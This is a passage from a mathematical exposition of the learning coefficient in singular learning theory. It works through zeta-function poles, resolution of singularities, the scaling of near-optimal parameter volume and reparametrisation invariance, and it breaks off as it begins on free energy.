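# Reading the learning coefficient as volume scaling, free energy and an effective parameter count

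## The learning coefficient and the three informal ways of describing it

The learning coefficient, usually written λ, is a positive rational number that measures the complexity of a statistical model in Bayesian inference. It is the central quantity of singular learning theory, which Sumio Watanabe developed for models such as neural networks, in which many parameter settings give exactly the same predictions. Classical statistics gives a model with d parameters a complexity penalty of (d/2) log n after n observations, which Watanabe's theory replaces with λ log n. The two penalties agree for well-behaved textbook models, where λ = d/2, but for other models λ can be much smaller than d/2.

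*Estimating Real Log Canonical Thresholds* (2019) traces the learning coefficient to papers that Watanabe published from 1999 onwards. Algebraic geometers call it the real log canonical threshold, or RLCT, and much of the literature uses the two names interchangeably. But conventions differ by a factor of two. In Graziani (2026), *A Note on the Learning Coefficient of Exceptional Singularities*, the threshold is 2λ, twice the learning coefficient.

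### Model, truth, prior and loss

A model is a family of probability distributions p(y | x, w), one for each setting w of d numerical parameters. In a neural network, w is the list of weights. The true distribution q generates the data, and the prior φ(w) is a probability density that describes which parameters are plausible before any data arrive. The learning coefficient depends on the model, the true distribution and the prior, so the same network architecture can have different learning coefficients for different data sources.

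A small regression model will serve as the running example. It predicts

y = abx + noise,

where the noise is normal with variance 1, the inputs x have an average square of 1, and the parameters are the two numbers a and b. This is about the smallest linear network there is, with one weight into a hidden unit and one weight out of it.

The sample loss L_n(w) is the average of −log p(y | x, w) over the n observations. In the example it is half the mean squared error, plus a constant. The expected loss L(w) is the average of the same quantity over the true distribution. By Bayes' rule, the posterior density over parameters is proportional to φ(w) exp(−nL_n(w)), where φ(w) is the prior. The posterior concentrates on low-loss parameters as n grows.

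What matters for λ is the excess loss K(w), the amount by which L(w) lies above its minimum. When some parameter reproduces the truth exactly, K(w) is the Kullback-Leibler divergence from the true distribution to the model's, a standard measure of how far apart two distributions are. Suppose the true relation is y = cx + noise for some fixed number c. Then

K(a, b) = ½(ab − c)².

### Parameters that are not unique

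The data can determine only the product ab. If c = 2, the settings (1, 2), (2, 1) and (4, ½) all give the same line, and the optimal parameters form a hyperbola. If c = 0, either a or b must be zero, so the optimal parameters form the two coordinate axes, which cross at the origin.

The Fisher information matrix detects this. Its entry in row i and column j is the average product of two derivatives of log p, one with respect to w_i and one with respect to w_j, and it measures how quickly the distribution changes as the parameter moves in each direction. For y = abx + noise the matrix is

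[ b²  ab ]
[ ab  a² ]

and its determinant is a²b² − a²b² = 0 at every point. The direction in which nothing changes is (a, −b): raise a by a small percentage, lower b by the same percentage, and the product stays put to first order. At the origin the whole matrix vanishes.

Lau, Furman and colleagues (2023), in *The Local Learning Coefficient*, call a model regular if different parameters always give different distributions and the Fisher information matrix is positive definite everywhere. A model that is not regular is singular. Suzuki, Ikejiri and Kurumadani (2026), in *Watanabe's Learning Coefficients in Item Response Theory*, state the conditions relative to a given truth: a single parameter minimises the divergence, it lies in the interior of the parameter space, and the Fisher information matrix is invertible there. The running example fails on either version. (Some authors count every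 model as singular and write "strictly singular" for those that are not regular.)

Some repetition is harmless. Swapping two hidden neurons of a network, together with their weights, leaves its function unchanged, but the two settings usually lie apart in parameter space. If there were no other repetition, the loss around each would still be an ordinary bowl, and classical statistics would still apply if we restricted attention to one copy. When equivalent parameters form a continuous curve or surface, as the hyperbola does, the Fisher information matrix degenerates and the classical approximations break down.

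Products like ab also appear in practical models. Suzuki and colleagues study a model of tests and questionnaires in which the chance of a correct answer depends on an item's "discrimination" multiplied by the difference between the respondent's ability and the item's difficulty. Doubling every discrimination while halving every ability and difficulty changes no prediction. If an item's discrimination is zero, its difficulty has no effect, just as b has no effect when a = 0.

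### The definition through the zeta function

Watanabe's formal definition starts from an integral called the zeta function of the model,

ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw,

in which z is a complex number. While the real part of z is positive the integral is harmless. For negative z the integrand K(w)^z blows up wherever K(w) = 0, and once z is negative enough the integral diverges. The function ζ nevertheless has a unique extension to the rest of the complex plane, apart from isolated points, the poles, at which it becomes infinite. All the poles are real, negative and rational, as *Statistical Learning Theory of Quasi-Regular Cases* (2011) states in setting out the definition. If the largest pole, meaning the one nearest to zero, is at −λ, then λ is the learning coefficient. The order of that pole is the multiplicity m, a positive integer: near the pole, ζ(z) grows like 1/(z + λ)^m.

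The simplest case takes two lines. Let w be a single parameter with a uniform prior on [−1, 1], so that φ = ½, and let K(w) = w². Then

ζ(z) = ½ ∫ |w|^(2z) dw = ∫₀¹ w^(2z) dw = 1/(2z + 1).

The only pole is at z = −½ and has order 1, so λ = ½ and m = 1, which matches d/2 for a regular model with one parameter. At this pole w^(2z) becomes 1/w, the first power, as z decreases from zero, whose integral down to w = 0 diverges. A flatter minimum moves the pole closer to zero. With K(w) = w⁴, the same calculation gives 1/(4z + 1) and λ = ¼.

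A few more cases are just as easy, because the integral splits into one-dimensional pieces or, for the round bowl, can be done in polar coordinates. The prior is uniform on the unit disc for the bowl, and on the interval [−1, 1] or the square [−1, 1]² for the other cases.

| Excess loss K | Zeta function | λ | m | d/2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| w² | 1/(2z + 1) | ½ | 1 | ½ |
| w⁴ | 1/(4z + 1) | ¼ | 1 | ½ |
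| w₁² + w₂² | 1/(z + 1) | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| ½a²b² | 2^(−z)/(2z + 1)² | ½ | 2 | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)) | ¼ | 1 | 1 |

The fourth row is the running example with c = 0. It has two parameters but the same learning coefficient as a regular model with one, and the crossing of the two axes raises the multiplicity. The last row has two distinct poles, at −½ and −¼, and the one nearer to zero determines the learning coefficient.

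### The formula after resolution of singularities

These integrals were easy because K was a product of powers of the coordinates or a plain round bowl. The excess loss of a real model is usually neither. A theorem that Heisuke Hironaka proved in 1964, the resolution of singularities, guarantees that one can always get to the product form for an analytic K (one that equals its Taylor series near each point), provided one changes coordinates in the right way and is willing to cover the neighbourhood with several overlapping coordinate systems, or charts. In each chart, with new coordinates u and w = g(u),

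K(g(u)) = a(u) · u₁^(2k₁) ⋯ u_d^(2k_d)

|g′(u)| = b(u) · |u₁|^(h₁) ⋯ |u_d|^(h_d).

Here a(u) and b(u) are factors that never vanish near the chart's origin and so cannot affect the poles (they have nothing to do with the parameters a and b of the example). The whole number k_j records how fast the excess loss vanishes as u_j goes to zero. The quantity |g′(u)| is the Jacobian determinant, the factor by which the change of coordinates stretches or squeezes volume, and h_j records how fast that factor vanishes. Along each coordinate the zeta function then reduces to an integral of u_j^(2k_j z + h_j), which equals 1/(2k_j z + h_j + 1) on [0, 1] and has its pole at z = −(h_j + 1)/(2k_j). The pole nearest to zero wins, so

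λ = min (h_j + 1)/(2k_j),

where the minimum runs over all charts and over all coordinates with k_j > 0. The multiplicity is the number of coordinates in a chart that attain this minimum, or the largest such number if several charts attain it. Suzuki and colleagues write out the restriction k_j > 0, which other expositions leave tacit. A coordinate with k_j = 0 does not change the order of vanishing of K and contributes no pole.

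The round bowl w₁² + w₂² shows why the formula needs the h_j. Setting w₁ = u₁ and w₂ = u₁u₂ turns this sum into the required product form. The loss becomes u₁²(1 + u₂²), where the second factor never vanishes, and the Jacobian factor is |u₁|. So k₁ = 1, h₁ = 1 and k₂ = 0, and the formula gives (1 + 1)/2 = 1. This chart covers the part of the plane where w₂ is at most comparable to w₁. Swapping the two coordinates covers the rest and gives the same value. Without the Jacobian factor, the formula would give ½, which is wrong for a regular model with two parameters.

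For the running example with c = 2, we can take ab − 2 and b as coordinates near any point of the hyperbola, so no resolution is needed. The loss is then half the square of the first coordinate and the Jacobian does not vanish, so λ = ½ and m = 1. There are many ways to resolve a given singularity, and they all give the same λ.

### Global and local coefficients

The zeta function integrates over the whole parameter space, but only the immediate surroundings of the optimal parameters can produce a pole. It therefore makes sense to compute the same number near one point P at a time, which gives the local learning coefficient λ(P). The global learning coefficient λ is the smallest of the local ones, a fact that *Programs as Singularities* (2025) and Suzuki and colleagues both use. *Learning Coefficients in Semi-Regular Models* (2024) explains that a calculation at any single optimal parameter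 therefore gives an upper bound on λ, and that an exact value requires checking them all, since two parameters with the same zero loss can have quite different surroundings.

Graziani works out a close relative of the running example that shows the difference. The model is b·a²·x² instead of abx, and the true function is zero. K is then a⁴b² up to a constant factor, and the optimal parameters are again the two axes. Away from the origin, the loss grows like b² as one steps off the axis b = 0, so the local coefficient there is ½. It grows like a⁴ as one steps off the axis a = 0, so the local coefficient there is ¼. At the origin, both factors vanish and the local coefficient is the smaller of the two values, ¼, which is also the global coefficient. The example also shows how λ depends on the true function, since λ would be ½ if that function were any nonzero multiple of x² that the model can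 produce in the interior of its parameter space.

Lau and colleagues extend the local definition to local minima that are not global minima, where neural network training may well end. They restrict the integral to a small ball around a local minimum w* and measure the excess loss from L(w*) instead of from the lowest loss anywhere. In an interview with Filan, *Singular Learning Theory with Daniel Murfet*, the mathematician Daniel Murfet describes a loss with ten parameters that looks like a sum of ten squares around its global minimum and like a sum of eight around a somewhat higher local minimum. The local coefficients at these minima are 5 and 4. The global coefficient is the smallest local coefficient among optimal parameters only, so it is 5.

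### Three readings, and who teaches them

Few people meet λ as the pole of a zeta function. They meet it in one of three informal descriptions:

- **Volume scaling:** λ is the exponent at which the volume V(ε) of near-optimal parameters, those whose excess loss is below a tolerance ε, shrinks as ε goes to zero.
- **Free energy:** λ is the coefficient of log n in the free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the probability that the model and prior together give to n observations.
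- **Effective parameter count:** λ is half the number of parameters that the model effectively has.

Introductions to the learning coefficient λ usually explain it through volume. Carroll (2023), in *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, a widely linked online introduction, defines λ as the volume exponent and leaves the zeta function to an appendix, noting that Watanabe uses the opposite order. Lau and colleagues (AISTATS 2025) also define the local coefficient by volume in the main text and leave the zeta function and the resolution formula to the appendices. Murfet, Wei and colleagues (2020), in *Deep Learning is Singular, and That's Good*, give the zeta function first but recommend volume as the easiest way to understand λ. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI safety*, a survey for mathematicians, works out how volume scales for w² and a²b² before defining a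 model.

The effective parameter count tends to appear alongside the other two descriptions, often as a gloss. Carroll uses it in a title, and Suzuki and colleagues infer it directly from λ = d/2 in regular models. Murfet describes λ to Filan as half the number of squares in the local expression of the loss, but immediately adds, "That's not how it's defined". The caution is justified, since a²b² is not a sum of squares in any coordinates. The gloss can also reverse the relationship. *Patterning* (2026) introduces λ as a measure of the effective dimensionality of the set of optimal parameters, yet in the example with eight squares among ten parameters, that set has dimension 2 while λ is 4. λ tracks the number of directions that lead away from the optimal set, and it gets smaller as the set takes up more room.

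Stating the volume definition of the learning coefficient requires only calculus, according to a commenter on *My impression of singular learning theory*, a post that recasts the theory as counting parameter settings. The commenter says that tools from algebraic geometry, such as resolution of singularities, are needed only to compute the coefficient's value.

This is sound as a guide for beginners. V(ε) is an ordinary integral, and the exponent is the limit of log(V(aε)/V(ε))/log a for any fixed positive a other than 1. But writing down a limit does not show that it exists, let alone that it is positive and rational. *Compressibility Measures Complexity* (2025) points out that the volume-scaling theorem is a consequence of Hironaka's theorem, so the definition by volume relies on it too to guarantee these properties. The guarantee can fail for a loss that is smooth but not analytic. For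 example, with K(w) = exp(−1/w²), V(ε) shrinks more slowly than any positive power of ε.

The other half of the claim, that the difficulty lies in computing the coefficient, is largely right outside the simplest cases. The examples in the table needed only calculus, but researchers have mostly found exact values for models in practical use one family at a time. *Singular Learning Theory for Factor Analysis* (Drton, Gross and colleagues, 2025) is devoted to formulas for a single classical family, and Suzuki and colleagues note that explicit formulas exist for only a small number of models. For most neural networks, the coefficient can only be estimated numerically. Lau and colleagues checked their estimator on deep linear networks with up to 100 million parameters, where theoretical values exist, and found close agreement. No true value was available for the image classifier they studied next,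 and they recommend comparing estimates between similar models over trusting the absolute numbers.

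## How the volume of near-optimal parameters gives an exponent

For simple losses, calculus gives the volume V(ε) of near-optimal parameters exactly, and λ appears as the power of the tolerance ε. Unless stated otherwise, the calculations below use plain length, area or volume and let each parameter run from −1 to 1. Weighting by a uniform prior would divide V(ε) by the volume of the whole box, which changes the prefactor but not the exponent.

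### Bowls and valleys

With one parameter and K(w) = cw², the near-optimal parameters are those with |w| < √(ε/c), an interval of length 2√(ε/c). With d parameters and

K(w) = c₁w₁² + ⋯ + c_d w_d²,

the substitution u_i = w_i√(c_i/ε) turns the condition K(w) < ε into u₁² + ⋯ + u_d² < 1, the inside of the unit ball. Each parameter contributes a factor √(ε/c_i) to the volume. Once ε is small enough for the region to fit inside the box,

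V(ε) = B_d · ε^(d/2) / √(c₁ ⋯ c_d),

where B_d is the volume of the unit ball in d dimensions (2, π and 4π/3 for d = 1, 2 and 3). The exponent is d/2 and not d because the loss grows with the square of the distance, so a tolerance of ε lets each parameter move by about √ε.

The curvatures c_i affect only the prefactor. The area is πε for w₁² + w₂² and πε/10 for w₁² + 100w₂², which is ten times smaller at every small tolerance but has the same exponent. In *From Global to Local*, Hitchcock and Hoogland (2025) write the prefactor as |det H|^(−1/2), leaving out a constant that depends only on d. Here H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the loss at the minimum. They point out that the formula fails at a degenerate minimum, where det H = 0 and the prefactor would be infinite.

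The simplest degenerate case is a valley, where the loss is the sum of the squares of d′ of the d parameters, with d′ < d. The remaining d − d′ parameters range over the whole box and multiply the volume by a fixed factor, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d′/2). For K = w₁² on a square of side 2 centered at the origin, the near-optimal region is a strip of width 2√ε and length 2, with area 4√ε.

The running example y = abx + noise behaves this way when the true slope is c = 2. Consider the stretch of the hyperbola ab = 2 with b between 1 and 2, which needs a larger box. The condition ½(ab − 2)² < ε means that ab is within √(2ε) of 2, so for each b the near-optimal values of a fill an interval of length 2√(2ε)/b. Integrating these lengths over b gives an area of 2√2 · log 2 · √ε, or about 1.96√ε (log is the natural logarithm throughout). The strip bends and changes width along the hyperbola,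 but the exponent is still ½.

Murfet and colleagues use the valley formula to show what goes wrong with an older measure of flatness, which Hochreiter and Schmidhuber introduced in 1997. It compares V(ε) with the reference volume ε^(d/2):

−log(V(ε)/ε^(d/2)) = ½ log(c₁ ⋯ c_d′) + ½(d − d′) log ε + constant.

If d′ = d, the log ε term vanishes and the measure depends only on the curvatures. If some directions are flat, that term goes to minus infinity as ε shrinks, and the result depends mostly on the tolerance the user chose.

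### Flatter minima and crossings

For K(w) = w⁴, the near-optimal parameters satisfy |w| < ε^(1/4), so V(ε) = 2ε^(1/4) and λ = ¼. At ε = 10⁻⁸, the near-optimal interval has length 0.02, compared with 0.0002 for w², because w⁴ is flatter near its minimum.

In the comments on *DSLT 1. The RLCT Measures the Effective Dimension of Neural Networks*, Carroll contrasts w⁴ with the shallow bowl w²/10 and remarks that, close to the minimum, a higher power makes a function much flatter than a low coefficient does. The bowl's interval has length 2√(10ε) until it fills the box, and it is longer than the quartic's for tolerances between 0.01 and 1. Below 0.01 the quartic's interval is longer, and the ratio of its length to the bowl's grows without limit as ε shrinks.

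Products of parameters take one more step. For K = w₁²w₂⁴, consider the quarter of the square where both parameters are positive. The condition K < ε becomes w₁ < √ε/w₂². When w₂ is below ε^(1/4) this bound exceeds 1, so every w₁ qualifies, and these points contribute an area of ε^(1/4). Larger values of w₂ contribute

∫ √ε/w₂² dw₂ = ε^(1/4) − √ε,

with the integral running from ε^(1/4) to 1. The four quarters together give V(ε) = 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε. The first term dominates for small ε, so λ = ¼.

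For K = x²y², which is the running example with c = 0 apart from a factor of ½, the condition is x < √ε/y. Values of y below √ε contribute √ε, and larger values contribute

∫ √ε/y dy = √ε · log(1/√ε) = ½√ε · log(1/ε),

with the integral running from √ε to 1. The total is

V(ε) = 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)).

The exponent is ½, as for a single strip, but a logarithm now multiplies the power of ε. The logarithm arises because the arms of the cross-shaped region widen towards the centre. At distance y from the centre, an arm has a half-width of √ε/y, so the stretch between y and 2y has the same area for every y. As ε shrinks, the number of such stretches that fit between the centre and the edge of the square grows logarithmically. For w₁²w₂⁴, the strip around the axis w₂ = 0 has a half-width of ε^(1/4)/√|w₁|. This strip also widens towards the centre, but slowly enough that the total area stays proportional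 to ε^(1/4).

When a loss is a sum of two parts that share no parameters, the exponents add. For w₁² + w₂⁴, rescaling w₁ by √ε and w₂ by ε^(1/4) turns the near-optimal region into a fixed shape, so V(ε) is proportional to ε^(1/2 + 1/4) = ε^(3/4). When the loss is a product of two such parts, its exponent is the smaller of the two, and if they are equal, V(ε) gains a factor of log(1/ε).

| Loss on the square | V(ε) for small ε | V(0.0001) | λ | m |
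|---|---|---|---|---|
| w₁² + w₂² | πε | 0.0003 | 1 | 1 |
| w₁² + w₂⁴ | about 3.50 ε^(3/4) | 0.0035 | ¾ | 1 |
| w₁² | 4√ε | 0.04 | ½ | 1 |
| w₁²w₂² | 4√ε (1 + ½ log(1/ε)) | 0.22 | ½ | 2 |
| w₁⁴ | 4ε^(1/4) | 0.40 | ¼ | 1 |
| w₁²w₂⁴ | 8ε^(1/4) − 4√ε | 0.76 | ¼ | 1 |

The losses w₁²w₂² and w₁²w₂⁴ are zero on the same set, the two axes, but they have different exponents. A commenter on *DSLT 1* warns that pictures of the theory often show only the set of optimal parameters, while λ also depends on how steeply the loss rises away from that set.

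### The cost of precision in bits

Lau and colleagues translate the exponent into information. Suppose someone has to tell another person where in the box the near-optimal parameters lie, and each bit of the message halves the part of the box still under consideration. Narrowing the box down to a region of volume V(ε) takes

log₂(V_total/V(ε))

bits, where V_total is the volume of the box. When V(ε) = cε^λ this equals λ log₂(1/ε) plus a constant. Halving the tolerance therefore costs λ more bits.

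For a regular model, this is half a bit per parameter, because halving the tolerance shrinks each parameter's range by a factor of √2, and log₂√2 = ½. A quadratic bowl with ten parameters therefore takes five bits per halving. The quartic w⁴ takes only a quarter of a bit, because its near-optimal interval shrinks by a factor of 2^(1/4).

Halving the tolerance ε reduces log₂ V(ε) by exactly λ bits when V(ε) is a pure power of ε. If V(ε) also has a logarithmic factor, the reduction approaches λ only as ε goes to zero. For x²y², where λ = 0.5, the reduction is 0.41 bits at ε = 10⁻⁴ and 0.45 bits at ε = 10⁻⁸.

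*Estimating the Local Learning Coefficient at Scale* (Furman and Lau, 2024) also describes λ as a kind of fractional dimension, because V(ε) scales like the volume of a λ-dimensional cube with sides of length ε. Other expositions give the dimension as 2λ. The two descriptions are consistent because the first measures the sides in units of loss and the second in units of distance, which scales as the square root of loss in a quadratic bowl. The factor of two has caused at least one published error.

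### The ratio formula and its misstatements

To extract λ from V(ε) without knowing the prefactor, compare the volume at two tolerances. If V(ε) = cε^λ, then V(aε)/V(ε) = a^λ for any positive a other than 1. Taking logarithms gives

λ = lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a as ε → 0.

The ratio formula has the same limit if a power of log(1/ε) multiplies ε^λ, because log(1/(aε))/log(1/ε) goes to 1 as ε → 0. The simpler quotient log V(ε)/log ε also has this limit but approaches it slowly, because the prefactor does not cancel. For K = w² at ε = 10⁻⁴, the quotient gives 0.42, while the ratio formula gives exactly ½.

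Murfet and colleagues introduce the ratio formula for valleys, to recover the number d′ of squares in the loss. Since V(ε) is proportional to ε^(d′/2), they write

d′ = 2 lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a

and name the right-hand side, including the 2, the volume codimension. They then state that the limit on the right-hand side equals λ in general. This is correct only if "the limit" leaves out the 2, as they evidently intend, because they go on to conclude that λ = d′/2. But the same passage opens by recommending that readers think of λ as a volume codimension, and by their own definition λ is half of one.

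Carroll follows this presentation. A reader who worked through the post by hand found that its formula for the dimension gave the wrong answer. Carroll agreed that there was a typo and replied with a corrected version,

λ = 2 lim log(V(aε)/V(ε)) / log a.

The formula in the post's comments has λ on the left, but its factor of 2 is right only for the number of squares, so it gives 2λ. For K = w², V(ε) = 2√ε, so V(aε)/V(ε) = √a and the limit of log[V(aε)/V(ε)]/log a is ½. This is λ, and doubling it gives 1, the number of squares. The main text of the post now has both formulas right, with the factor of 2 only in the one for the number of squares.

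Carroll and Murfet and colleagues both omit the logarithm, writing the general volume law as a constant times ε^λ plus smaller terms. This is false for x²y², where V(ε)/√ε grows without bound as ε → 0. Murfet and colleagues state that they assume a multiplicity of m = 1, which would exclude this case, but they derive it from the condition that no nearby parameter has a smaller local coefficient. That condition does not guarantee m = 1. In the running example with c = 0, every point on the two axes, including the origin, has local coefficient ½, so the origin meets the condition even though its multiplicity is 2.

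### Why the zeta function gives the same number

The zeta function of the model, ζ(z) = ∫ K(w)^z φ(w) dw, adds up K(w)^z parameter by parameter. One can also add it up by loss value. If V(t) is the prior-weighted volume, the parameters whose excess loss lies between t and t + dt have total prior weight dV(t), and each contributes t^z. Hence

ζ(z) = ∫ t^z dV(t).

Suppose V(t) = ct^λ for t up to 1. Then dV(t) = cλt^(λ−1) dt, and the integral from 0 to 1 is

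ζ(z) = cλ ∫ t^(z+λ−1) dt = cλ/(z + λ).

The exponent λ of the volume appears as a pole at z = −λ. Volume at larger t cannot affect this pole, because t^z stays finite when t is bounded away from zero.

A logarithm in the volume raises the order of the pole. The relevant integral is

∫ t^(s−1) (−log t)^(m−1) dt = (m − 1)!/s^m,

again from 0 to 1, with s = z + λ. For x²y² with a uniform prior, V(t) = √t (1 + ½ log(1/t)), whose derivative simplifies to ¼ t^(−1/2) log(1/t). The formula then gives ζ(z) = ¼/(z + ½)² = 1/(2z + 1)², with a double pole at −½. For w₁²w₂⁴ the prior-weighted volume is 2t^(1/4) − t^(1/2), and its two terms produce the two poles at −¼ and −½ of the zeta function 1/((2z + 1)(4z + 1)). The pole nearest to zero belongs to the term that shrinks most slowly, which is why the largest pole gives the exponent.

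Going back from poles to volume takes more care. A pole at −λ gives a clean power law only if the zeta function has no other poles with the same real part, since those would make the volume oscillate. For analytic losses all the poles are real, so these oscillations do not occur.

*Algebraic Analysis for Singular Statistical Estimation* (Watanabe, 1999) uses Sato's b-function in proving that λ is rational and m is a natural number. In the simple case K = w², differentiating K^(z+1) twice gives (2z + 2)(2z + 1)K^z, so an integral of K^z equals an integral involving K^(z+1), divided by (2z + 2)(2z + 1). The new integral converges further to the left in the complex plane, so this extends the zeta function to values of z where its defining integral diverges. The only possible poles at this step are the zeros of (2z + 2)(2z + 1), which are −½ and −1. With a uniform prior on [−1, 1], the pole at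 −1 cancels and the zeta function is 1/(2z + 1).

### What resolution does to a volume

A reader of *DSLT 1* asked which change of coordinates could turn K = w₁² + w₂² into a product of powers. No ordinary invertible change can, because K is zero only at the origin, while a product of powers is zero along at least one whole line. The earlier substitution w₁ = u₁, w₂ = u₁u₂, known as a blow-up, avoids this problem by replacing the origin with a line. The new coordinate u₂ is the slope of the ray from the origin to (w₁, w₂), and every point on the line u₁ = 0 maps to the origin, whatever the value of u₂.

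That substitution gave the loss u₁²(1 + u₂²) and the Jacobian factor |u₁|. For a fixed slope u₂, the near-optimal values are those with |u₁| < r, where r² = ε/(1 + u₂²), and integrating |u₁| over them gives r². Slopes between −1 and 1 therefore contribute

∫ ε/(1 + u₂²) du₂ = πε/2.

The second chart covers the steeper slopes, with w₁ and w₂ exchanged, and contributes the same amount. The total is πε, the area of a disc of radius √ε, so the resolved calculation agrees with the direct one and gives λ = 1. The factor |u₁| compensates for stretching one point into a line.

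The same calculation works for any loss after resolution. If K behaves like u^(2k) in one coordinate and the volume factor like |u|^h, the near-optimal volume in that coordinate is

∫ |u|^h du = (2/(h + 1)) · ε^((h+1)/(2k)),

where the integral covers |u| < ε^(1/(2k)). With several coordinates, the smallest exponent dominates, as in the earlier formula for λ, and each additional coordinate that ties for the minimum contributes one factor of log(1/ε). Adding up finitely many charts does not change this form.

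### What Watanabe's theorem adds

This argument leads to the result behind the volume definition, Theorem 7.1 of Watanabe's 2009 textbook *Algebraic Geometry and Statistical Learning Theory*. In the form that Lau and colleagues use, as ε goes to zero,

V(ε) = cε^λ (−log ε)^(m−1) + smaller terms,

with c > 0, λ a positive rational number and m a positive integer. The theorem guarantees that the exponent exists for every loss that meets its conditions, and that it is rational, as a ratio of the whole numbers h_j + 1 and 2k_j. It also restricts the correction to a whole power of the logarithm, so a law such as √ε · √log(1/ε) cannot occur. The conditions concern the loss, the parameter space and the prior. K must be analytic, the parameter space must be closed and bounded with edges that analytic inequalities define, and the prior must be a smooth positive function times a non-negative analytic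 one.

The theorem does not supply the value of λ. In *Exact Algebraic Computation of Learning Coefficients for Two-Dimensional Singular Models*, Sergeant-Perthuis, Tsigaridas and Tsukahara (2026) describe explicit resolution as generally impractical and present what they believe is the first algorithm that finds the exact local coefficient of any polynomial in two variables. Their method builds on a geometric shortcut that goes back to Varchenko in 1976. Each term x^α y^β of the polynomial gives a point (α, β) in the plane. The Newton polygon is the convex hull of these points and everything above and to the right of each one. If the diagonal α = β enters the polygon at (δ, δ), then in good cases λ = 1/δ.

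This holds for the toy losses. For x²y² the polygon is the quadrant with its corner at (2, 2), so δ = 2 and λ = ½. For x²y⁴ the corner is at (2, 4) and the diagonal enters the polygon at (4, 4), so λ = ¼. For x² + y² the edge runs from (2, 0) to (0, 2) and the diagonal meets it at (1, 1), so λ = 1.

The polygon gives the wrong exponent for (x − y)² = x² − 2xy + y². This function has the same polygon as x² + y², which would suggest λ = 1, but it is zero along the line x = y and has λ = ½. Using x − y as a coordinate gives the correct value. For two variables, a suitable change of coordinates always exists, but Varchenko's procedure for finding it may never terminate. Sergeant-Perthuis and colleagues identify the cases where this happens and treat them separately.

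### Losses that have no such exponent

The earlier example of a smooth but non-analytic loss, K(w) = exp(−1/w²) with K(0) = 0, shows how the guarantee can fail. The condition K < ε becomes w² < 1/log(1/ε), so for small ε

V(ε) = 2/√log(1/ε).

The near-optimal interval has length 0.54 at ε = 10⁻⁶ and still 0.13 at ε = 10⁻¹⁰⁰. The ratio V(aε)/V(ε) goes to 1 as ε → 0, so the ratio formula gives 0 rather than a positive exponent. The zeta function doesn't give a positive exponent either. Its integral diverges for negative z, and near zero it behaves like 1 − √(πz), which has a branch point at z = 0, where one would look for a pole.

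A second example, K(w) = w²(2 + sin log|w|), lies between w² and 3w². V(ε) must then lie between 2√(ε/3) and 2√ε, so log V(ε)/log ε converges to ½, but the ratio formula does not converge. Shrinking w by a factor of e^(2π) leaves the sine unchanged and shrinks the loss by exactly e^(4π), about 287,000. V(ε)/√ε therefore returns to the same value each time ε falls by that factor, and varies in between. The number of bits needed to halve the tolerance keeps oscillating between about 0.39 and 0.70 as ε shrinks. In the zeta function, the oscillation appears as poles off the real line, with real part −½. This loss has a continuous first derivative but no second derivative at zero.

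The guarantee that the exponent is rational also depends on the loss being analytic. For example, the loss |w|^α has exponent 1/α, which can be any positive number, but it is analytic only when α is an even whole number.

The condition matters in practice because the widely used ReLU activation function, max(0, x), has a kink at zero. A network built from it is not an analytic function of its weights, so the theorem does not automatically apply. Carroll thinks the results probably extend to non-analytic losses under suitable conditions. The sine example shows that being close to a quadratic would not be enough.

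### Changing the coordinates

The same model can be written with different parameters, and a useful measure of complexity should not depend on that choice. Suppose v = g(w) is a new set of parameters, where g and its inverse are both smooth, and every v has the same loss as the corresponding w. By the change-of-variables formula, the near-optimal volume in the new coordinates is

Ṽ(ε) = ∫ |det g′(w)| dw,

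where the integral covers the old near-optimal region. On a closed ball around the minimum, the factor |det g′(w)| is continuous and never zero, so it lies between two positive constants C₁ and C₂. Therefore

C₁V(ε) ≤ Ṽ(ε) ≤ C₂V(ε).

Taking logarithms and dividing by log ε removes the constants in the limit, so both volumes have the same λ. They also have the same m, since a different power of the logarithm would send the ratio Ṽ(ε)/V(ε) to zero or infinity. Lau and colleagues prove invariance this way and stress that it holds only in the limit, because the volume at any fixed ε can change. For K = w², substituting v = 10w changes the loss to v²/100 and the volume from 2√ε to 20√ε.

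By the same inequality, a prior that is continuous and positive near the minimum cannot affect λ, because it lies between two positive constants there. If one transforms the prior density along with the parameters, the prior-weighted volume does not change, even at finite ε. The discrepancy between V(ε) and Ṽ(ε) arises from using plain volume, or a new uniform prior, in each coordinate system.

The inverse of g must also be smooth. For example, the substitution w = v³ is smooth and invertible, but its inverse, the cube root, has infinite slope at zero. The loss w² becomes v⁶, so volume measured uniformly in v gives an exponent of 1/6 instead of 1/2. Transforming the prior as well adds a density factor of 3v², and the formula (h + 1)/(2k) with h = 2 and k = 3 gives 1/2 again.

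Invariance matters because of an objection that Dinh and colleagues raised in *Sharp Minima Can Generalize For Deep Nets* (2017) to an idea many researchers had proposed, that networks at flat minima generalise better. Multiplying the weights into a ReLU neuron by a positive number and dividing the weights out of it by the same number doesn't change what the network computes, so its performance on new data stays the same. But this rescaling can make a minimum look much sharper or flatter by measures based on the Hessian or on nearby volume.

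The running example has the same symmetry. With c = 2, the parameter settings (1, 2) and (100, 0.02) give the same line, and the local learning coefficient is ½ at both. But the largest second derivative of the loss at an optimal point is a² + b², which is 5 at the first point and about 10,000 at the second. Inside a small disc of fixed radius around an optimal point, the near-optimal strip has a width proportional to 1/√(a² + b²), so the disc around the second point contains about 1/45 as much near-optimal area. The rescaling preserves area, but it stretches a disc around the first point into a long ellipse around the second, whereas a flatness measure uses the same round disc at both.

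This answers the objection for the exact coefficient, since rescaling is a smooth invertible change of parameters. An estimate from a sampler needs a separate check, because the sampler takes steps of finite size in particular coordinates. Furman and Lau checked this for ReLU networks and found their estimates invariant under rescaling, provided the sampler used suitable preconditioning, which adapts the step size to each parameter.

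The coefficient is invariant because it ignores the prefactor, which contains all the information about curvature. As Lau and colleagues acknowledge, it equals d/2 at every minimum of a regular model, however sharp or shallow, so it cannot distinguish between them. The objection also concerns how to measure flatness, and it leaves open whether flatness and generalisation tend to go together in trained networks. *Estimating the Probability of Sampling a Trained Neural Network at Random* (2025) accepts the counterexamples but still judges the link fairly robust, both empirically and theoretically.

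## From volume to free energy

The free energy is F_n = −log Z_n, where

Z_n = ∫ exp(−nL_n(w)) φ(w) dw

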